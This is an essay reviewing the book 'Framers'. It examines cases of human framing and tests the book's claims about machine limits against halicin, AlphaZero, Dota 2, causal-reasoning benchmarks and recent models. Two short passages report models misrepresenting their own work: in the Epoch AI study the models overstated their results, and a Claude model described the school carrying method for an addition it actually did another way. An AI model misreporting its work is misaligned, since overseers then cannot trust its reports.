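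WHO had reason to fear a false alarm, because critics had accused it of alarmism after it declared its first international emergency, over swine flu, in 2009. De Véricourt (2018) explains in *Death defying decisions* that he, Saed Alizamir and Shouqiang Wang studied warning systems and found that an agency with low credibility tends to play down risks to regain it. Emails that the Associated Press obtained also show that senior WHO officials worried in June 2014 that a declaration would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. Budget cuts had also weakened WHO's ability to respond.

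Framing probably still mattered. In an internal draft from 2014, the WHO admitted that its experts had failed to see that the usual methods of containment wouldn't work in a region with porous borders and broken health systems. Their causal model was mistaken in a way close to what de Véricourt and Hilary had described. But incentives and money also played a part, and nobody can say how much of the five months' delay was due to each factor.

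### BioNTech in January 2020

De Véricourt told Haufe that the founders of BioNTech, the German company that later developed a Covid-19 vaccine with Pfizer, foresaw the pandemic in January 2020 from very little data. He said they could do this because they applied the right frame, a model of how a virus spreads through networks of people. They then devoted all their resources to a vaccine.

The founders' account supports the main point. On January 24 Uğur Şahin, the chief executive, read a study in *The Lancet* about a family from Shenzhen who had visited Wuhan. Those infected included a relative who had stayed at home and a child without symptoms. Şahin looked up Wuhan's transport links, concluded that the virus had probably already spread well beyond the city, and started a vaccine project within days. But BioNTech had more than 1,300 employees and a stock-market listing, so it was not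 quite the small start-up that de Véricourt describes, and it kept its cancer research going.

The frame was also ordinary epidemiology. A week before Şahin read the study, researchers at Imperial College London had used air travel and three cases found abroad to estimate that Wuhan had about 1,700 infections, when the official count was 41. Moderna and American government scientists had already designed a vaccine. Şahin was unusual in how quickly he committed his company's effort on the basis of the model.

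To predict a pandemic, Şahin needed one very informative piece of data as well as a good frame. The network model alone was not enough, because the SARS virus of 2003 also travelled from China along airline routes, yet public health workers stopped it after about 8,000 cases, partly because people with SARS rarely infected others before they fell ill. The child who had the new virus without symptoms suggested that it would be harder to stop.

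### Framing in groups

Şahin ran his company and could act on his own conclusion, but in most organisations the person with the better frame has to persuade somebody else. Cukier and colleagues attribute Nokia's decline to misframing. Nokia led the world in phone sales in 2008, but it thought about phones as the telecoms industry did and tried to make them smaller, cheaper and more reliable. Apple thought of the iPhone as a computer that could gain new features through software. The writers add that Apple came to dominate the market, and it did take most of the profits, but phones running Google's Android soon outsold the iPhone by a wide margin.

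Timo Vuori and Quy Huy interviewed 76 people, mostly Nokia managers and engineers, for a study of the company published in 2016. Many people at Nokia had known that its software was falling behind, but middle managers were afraid to tell their superiors. This suggests that some employees already had the better frame, but it didn't reach top management.

The guide's procedure for teams is meant to prevent this. Each person first frames the problem alone, and then the members share their views and decide together. Otherwise, the first confident speaker tends to set the terms for everyone else. During the discussion, members should seek dissent instead of confirmation. De Véricourt adds that leaders must make room for "corporate Cassandras", named after the Trojan princess who foretold the truth and was never believed. At the Berkman Klein Center event, Mayer-Schönberger described such a person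 as someone who can tell the truth without being fired.

There is decent evidence for most of this. Experiments on brainstorming have repeatedly found that people produce more ideas when they work separately and then pool their ideas than when they work as a group. In research by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, a person who really disagreed stimulated better thinking than one who played devil's advocate, so a leader can't get the full benefit by assigning the role. Ideas for Leaders' *Bad Framing Leads to Bad Decisions and Bad (Even Fatal) Actions* describes research on how groups commit themselves to a wrong frame, based on the case of Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man whom anti-terrorist police shot dead in London in 2005. The officers following him had doubts, but these faded as word passed between teams.

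De Véricourt's example of failure is Merrill Lynch under chief executive Stanley O'Neal. In October 2007 the investment bank wrote off about $8 billion, mostly on mortgage investments, and O'Neal left within a week. De Véricourt told Haufe that O'Neal hadn't included people with a different view of how the market works. The bank's history broadly supports this. In 2006 it dismissed Jeffrey Kronthal, an executive who had tried to limit its exposure to risky mortgages, which then grew quickly. Goldman Sachs was watching the same market and began cutting its exposure in December 2006. But Merrill also paid bonuses for the volume of deals, so a dissenter who stayed would have been arguing against deals that raised his colleagues' pay.

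### Many frames, and the one exception

*Framers* extends the same advice to whole societies under the name of frame pluralism, the coexistence of many different frames. Mayer-Schönberger told Fitch that the case for it is practical, whatever its moral value. In quiet times, the friction that disagreement causes is simply a drawback, but when circumstances change, a society with many frames is more likely to have one that fits.

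His example of a country that lacked it is Japan. In the Haufe interview, he attributed Japan's long slump to a "cognitive monoculture" that perfected analogue cameras while the world moved to smartphones. This is a poor example, because Japanese companies led the world in digital cameras too, and Sony makes many of the image sensors in smartphones. Economists usually explain the slump by the collapse of a property and share bubble, slow repair of the banks and an ageing population.

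*Framers* rejects only frames that deny other frames the right to exist. Mayer-Schönberger names Nazism and communism. The book's first chapter, however, presents the communist frame beside the capitalist one as an ordinary way of looking at the world, which reduces everything to class struggle. These two treatments of communism are consistent if the objection is to suppression. A historian can explain a strike by class conflict without suppressing other frames, as a government does when it jails historians for offering other explanations.

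Mayer-Schönberger sometimes states the exception more broadly, so that it covers any frame that claims to be the only true one. That would include much of science and most religions. An astronomer who says that the Earth goes round the sun denies that the sun goes round the Earth, but this does no harm as long as others are free to argue back.

### Reviews and objections

Reviewers mostly liked the book by Cukier and colleagues. Kirkus Reviews called it an "astute analysis of problem-solving" more than a guide to success. Dylan Schleicher, reviewing it for the bookseller Porchlight, repeated the Lysenko story as a warning against rigid frames. In *Doing the same thing, expecting different results*, Mann (2023) warned that people are drawn to frames that have worked before. The *Financial Times*, as quoted by the publisher, called the book a "tightly written prescription for smart thinking".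 Morgan welcomed its support for real diversity of views but noted that it redefines a "roll call of great thinkers or innovators" as framers.

That remark comes close to a serious objection, that the examples were chosen after everyone knew how they ended. The best reply is that MSF spoke and Şahin acted before the outcome, so nobody invented their frames afterwards. But they were still picked from all the people who raised alarms. In 1976, American health officials saw a few cases of swine flu among soldiers as a possible return of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, and no pandemic came. *Framers* does not count how often bold reframing ends like that.

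A related worry is that people may only be able to tell whether a frame fitted when it is too late. A partial answer, from the guide, is to ask what would have to change for you to want to frame the situation differently. A team that writes down its answer in advance has a test. In Guinea, WHO's frame implied that the outbreak would stay small and die out, while MSF's concerns implied new chains of infection in cities and across borders. New cases fell for several weeks that spring, and WHO looked right, but in June cases rose fast in Sierra Leone and Liberia. Nobody could have been certain in March, but the better frame was recognisable weeks before WHO declared an emergency in August.

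At the Berkman Klein Center event, Sabelo Mhlambi, who works on the ethics of technology, asked what happens if the right frame exists but powerful interests prevent people from choosing it. Mayer-Schönberger agreed that there would be resistance. He pointed to proposals for more public deliberation and said that "we have to be persuasive, and we have to be persistent".

Persuasion would not have saved Vavilov. Mayer-Schönberger had given a better answer a few minutes earlier, when he drew on the political philosopher Judith Shklar to argue that rights are of little use to people who are too afraid or too weak to use them. European law, for example, gives individuals rights over their data, but hardly anyone can take on Facebook alone. Malavika Jayaram, the other guest, suggested designing protections into products and institutions so that the burden falls on the powerful rather than the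 weakest users, but somebody with power still has to agree to build those protections.

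## What the authors leave to machines

Cukier, Mayer-Schönberger and de Véricourt propose that people supply the frame, by deciding what the problem is, which causes matter and which data to use, and that machines compute within it. In June 2021 de Véricourt wrote, under his name alone, that an AI system "can neither generalize nor explain". The phrasing is probably joint, because the same words appear in the first chapter of "Framers". He had made a similar point to Coles in January 2020, saying that AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players and that there was no explanation for its strategy, "just the data".

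His position contains four claims that can be tested separately:

1. Machines can't generalise beyond the data they learned from.
2. They can't explain their results.
3. They can't reason about counterfactuals.
4. They can't pose the problem.

All four are plainly true of some programs. For example, a short search program can solve the four-quart pitcher puzzle once someone has stated it. The pitchers can hold only 24 combinations of whole quarts, so the program can start with both empty, try every permitted move from each combination it reaches, and find a six-move solution. It will never tilt a pitcher to measure half, because the programmer didn't list tilting as a move. The AI systems that the book discusses are harder to judge.

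### Halicin

*Framers* opens with halicin, an antibiotic announced in February 2020 by an MIT team led by the computer scientist Regina Barzilay and the bioengineer James Collins. Cukier and colleagues credit the team for seeing the problem differently, while newspapers credited AI. Drug developers usually look for molecules that resemble known antibiotics, whereas this team asked only whether a molecule kills bacteria.

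*A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (Stokes, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team tested 2,335 compounds, mostly approved drugs, on the bacterium *E. coli* and found that 120 stopped it growing. They then used these results to train a neural network to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would stop growth. (The book describes all of the compounds as antimicrobial, but the network also needed failures to learn from.) The network ranked about 6,000 molecules from a library of drugs and drug candidates. When the team tested the top 99, 51 worked, compared with two of the 63 at the bottom of the ranking.

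From the 51, the researchers looked for a molecule with low predicted toxicity and little resemblance to the training compounds. They chose halicin, which other scientists had studied as a treatment for diabetes. Later the network scored more than 107 million molecules from another database. The team tested 23 of them, and eight worked.

So people chose the goal, the training compounds, the libraries and the criteria. They also worked out in the laboratory that halicin disrupts the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which bacteria use for energy. The network had no information about mechanisms. All of this fits the book's account.

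But researchers were already asking whether a substance kills bacteria when they found most of today's antibiotics by testing what soil microbes produce. Stokes and colleagues present the network's way of representing molecules as new. Earlier models relied on descriptions that experts had designed, while this one largely learned its own. Four comparison models that used only expert-designed descriptions ranked halicin between 273rd and 1,987th, too low to be among the 99 molecules the team tested. The team's model ranked it 89th, and a version without any expert-designed features ranked it 61st.

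The discovery seems to have depended on a description of molecules that the network learned and no person supplied. That description isn't a frame in the book's sense, because it isn't a causal model of a bacterium. The network also generalised further than de Véricourt's claim suggests. On a scale of structural similarity from 0 to 1, halicin scores about 0.37 against the closest training compound and 0.21 against the closest antibiotic. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*, a paper from October 2026, reports that older models often failed on structurally new compounds.

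Researchers have used AI to find other antibiotic candidates since halicin. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics*, a February 2026 review, presents halicin as one of several that were found this way and confirmed in experiments. In August 2025 Collins's group moved from finding molecules to designing them. Aarti Krishnan and colleagues used generative models to propose more than 36 million compounds, made 24 of them and found that seven worked, including one that cleared a drug-resistant skin infection in mice.

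Two months later Jonathan Stokes, the first author of the halicin paper, and his group at McMaster University reported another antibiotic, enterololin. They used an AI model to predict how it works, and laboratory experiments confirmed the prediction that it binds to a group of proteins that carry material to the bacterium's outer membrane. In halicin's case, *Framers* credits people with that step, saying they "reapplied their biological lens" to understand why the drug worked. With enterololin, the model produced the first causal hypothesis, though people still chose the disease and checked the answer.

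### AlphaZero

*Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that AlphaGo learned Go partly from records of human games, and that its successors learned by playing against themselves. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it no knowledge of the games beyond their rules.

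For each position, a neural network produces a probability p for every move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then simulates continuations, spending most of its time on promising ones, and these simulations yield better move probabilities, π. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty for large weights

where z is the actual result. The first term pulls the estimate towards what happened, and the second pulls the network's first impression of a move towards what the search concluded. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a match of 100 games it won 28 and drew 72.

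People gave AlphaZero its learning method, the definition of winning and the rules of chess, which are a perfect causal model of the game. "Framers" concludes that AlphaZero hadn't conceived a new strategy, because it can't conceive of anything, and that people had to find the concepts in its moves.

DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, which supports Mayer-Schönberger's remark to Haufe New Management that AI has to start over when the situation changes. Within chess, though, AlphaZero generalised far beyond the positions it had trained on. The book mentions 44 million training games. At about 80 moves each, they contain roughly 3.5 billion positions, while chess has something like 10⁴⁷. Nearly every position in the middle of a match game was new to it.

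Mayer-Schönberger also told Haufe that machines "just sample the elements systematically" and can't reduce countless options to the essential ones. This is a fair description of the pitcher program but a poor one of AlphaZero, which beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It won by choosing better which positions to examine, which is close to what *Framers* says constraints do for people.

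The book is partly right about explanation. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues published a method for finding concepts in AlphaZero's network that human games don't contain. They picked positions that illustrated these concepts and showed four top grandmasters how AlphaZero played them. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. Researchers had to prepare this lesson because AlphaZero couldn't have given it. But the network had already learned the concepts they extracted, so it is hard to credit those concepts only to people.

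DeepMind had also weakened the argument about rules before the book came out. In December 2020 it published MuZero, a program that matched AlphaZero in all three games by learning to predict the consequences of moves instead of simulating them with a copy of the rules. Programmers still told it which moves were legal in the current position and who had won.

### The Dota 2 system

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 an OpenAI system beat the world champions 2–0. De Véricourt argues that the system relied on human mental models, because it didn't learn what counted as a reward and people "had to peck at a keyboard" to put in the right causal frames.

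Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) confirm in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the team wrote the rewards by hand. Each player gained 5 points for a win and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 for a death. The team drew up the list at the start of the project from its own knowledge of the game. It rewarded gold because gold helps players win, so the list does contain causal beliefs, as de Véricourt says. The team also scripted which items to buy and restricted play to 17 of the game's 117 characters.

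The team also ran a smaller experiment that rewarded only winning. This system reached 155 on a skill scale where random play scores 0, a bot with hand-written rules scores about 105, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. It learned much more slowly, and nobody has shown that it could have reached 254. The hand-written rewards seem to have helped mainly by making training fast enough to be practical.

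Someone still had to specify that winning was the goal, but the system learned a good deal of the causal model, meaning how the game works, by playing. De Véricourt's argument conflates this model with the goal, which is a statement about what people want.

### Pearl's three levels

The claim about counterfactuals needs a more exact definition than the book gives. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question:

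- Association, P(y | x), is how likely y is when we observe x.
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is how likely y is if we make x happen.
- A counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′), is how likely y would have been under x, given that x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

Suppose a shop's daily sales are 10A + U, where A is 1 if the shop advertises and 0 if it doesn't, and U depends on how many people walk past. U averages 30 on busy days and 10 on quiet ones. The owner advertises only on busy days, so average sales are 40 with an advertisement and 10 without. This association makes advertising appear to add 30. If she advertised on randomly chosen days, she would find that it adds only 10.

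Now suppose she advertised yesterday, sold 37, and wants to know what she would have sold without advertising. She first works out that U must have been 27, then sets A to 0 and gets 27. This counterfactual answer differs from the 20 she sells on an average day without advertising because it depends on what happened yesterday as well as on the causal model.

In Pearl's terms, Kennedy's question about a blockade was an intervention, while the Earth without human emissions is a counterfactual.

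Pearl argued in 2018 that the machine learning of the time was limited to finding associations. This is true of the halicin network, which learned what kinds of molecular structure go with dead bacteria, but not of AlphaZero or the Dota system, which learned from the results of their own actions. Language models learn first from text, which is a form of observation, but many of those texts contain reports of experiments or arguments about what would have happened otherwise.

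In 2025, Hanna Dettki and colleagues tested causal reasoning in people and four language models. They described problems in which two causes can produce the same effect, and asked how likely one of the events was given the others. GPT-3.5 often gave nonsensical answers. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were often closer to the correct probabilities than people were, but these three models didn't fully account for the fact that, when the effect has occurred, finding one cause present should make the other less likely.

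Models did worse on formal counterfactuals. For *CounterBench*, Yuefei Chen and colleagues wrote about 1,000 questions, some with made-up names so that models couldn't rely on real-world knowledge. Most models did about as well as guessing. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues used small computer programs with a hidden value. A model had to infer the hidden value from the output, change an input, and work out the new output, as the shop owner did to get 27. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet were 25 to 40 percent less accurate on these questions than on ones about interventions.

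That is a real weakness, and it appears at the level where we would expect it from de Véricourt's claim. But doing worse there doesn't mean the models can't do it. Vashishtha and colleagues also found that training smaller models by reward on such programs improved them, and that the improvement carried over to counterfactual problems in ordinary words. The models in these tests are well over a year old.

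### What newer systems can do

ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent test of learning by intervention. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what each action does and what the goal is. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all the games and that leading models scored under 1 percent. At that point the book's position looked strong. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. People adapted the setup but didn't tell the model the rules of each game. It is no longer tenable to say flatly that machines can't generalise to unfamiliar situations.

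Mathematics provides another test. In December 2026 Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. Claude built a counterexample, an object that meets all the stated conditions but lacks the property in question. Mathematicians had posed the problem, but solving it took imagination under very tight constraints, and no collection of past data contained the answer. The proof also gives reasons that anyone with the training can check, so it counts against the claim about explanation as well.

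De Véricourt told Haufe that employees expect a reason for a bonus or a promotion and that machines don't give one. Language models can now generate a reason for anything, but not always the true one. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how a version of Claude adds 36 and 59. It estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model's answer was the school method of carrying the one. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people also misreport why they chose something, so a manager would be wise to check the reasons from either.

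The claim that machines can't pose problems has held up best. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. They had a goal and the means to test ideas, but didn't find the framing that had worked for people.

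The word "can't" is too strong even here. In 2025 the company Sakana AI gave a system the broad topic of a machine-learning workshop and let it choose its own hypotheses, run the experiments and write the papers. Its staff submitted three of the papers, and one scored high enough for acceptance before they withdrew it as planned. The system posed a question, though a modest one within an existing field. *Framers* says that people rarely succeed at inventing a completely new frame, so it would be unfair to demand one from a machine as proof that it can frame at all.

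### De Véricourt's later views

De Véricourt returned to the subject after ChatGPT appeared, in an undated podcast, Born & Kepler's *AI, Innovation & the Future*. He still says that "machines are not reframing anything" and that their recommendations remain tied to their training data. He argues that any idea AI produces must already be in that data, where people have overlooked it. He contrasts this with Einstein, who could imagine black holes without any observations of them.

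The example is slightly unlucky, because Karl Schwarzschild found the solution that describes a black hole, and Einstein published a paper in 1939 arguing that such objects couldn't form. The general point about data is also hard to test, because "already in the data" can cover anything that follows from it. In that sense, the textbooks already contained the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, along with every other theorem that people have proved from the same definitions.

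Other parts of the interview credit machines with more than the 2021 article does. He expects AI to give people ideas they wouldn't have had without it, and calls this its most exciting use. He also rejects the common view that intuition sets people apart, since AlphaGo beat Go masters at a game they play by intuition. In his retelling of halicin, the machine points to a molecule without knowing why it might work, and scientists take over from there. He qualifies the claim with "to this day" and "the way we know them", which leaves room for future machines, but he doesn't withdraw it there or, apparently, in any later statement.

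In his formal research, de Véricourt studies a narrower question, how people decide when a machine advises them. In a 2023 paper with Huseyin Gurkan, a doctor supervises a machine that recommends for or against biopsies. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she orders the biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she may therefore doubt forever whether the machine is better than she is, and keep overruling it from time to time. She may also come to believe that it is better when it isn't.

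With Tamer Boyacı and Caner Canyakmaz, he modelled a person with limited attention who receives accurate but incomplete information from a machine. In their model the machine always makes decisions more accurate overall, but it can increase one kind of error, such as false alarms. It can also make the person work harder, particularly when she is already short of time. Both papers are mathematical and mostly assume the division of labour rather than test it. But the biopsy result is awkward for the book, which puts people in charge of machines without addressing how they would know when to defer to them.

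Framing may not remain a purely human job either. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment in which 348 people evaluated start-ups, some with a language model and some without. Using the model changed how participants represented the problem, but the experiment found no significant effect on how well they predicted outcomes.
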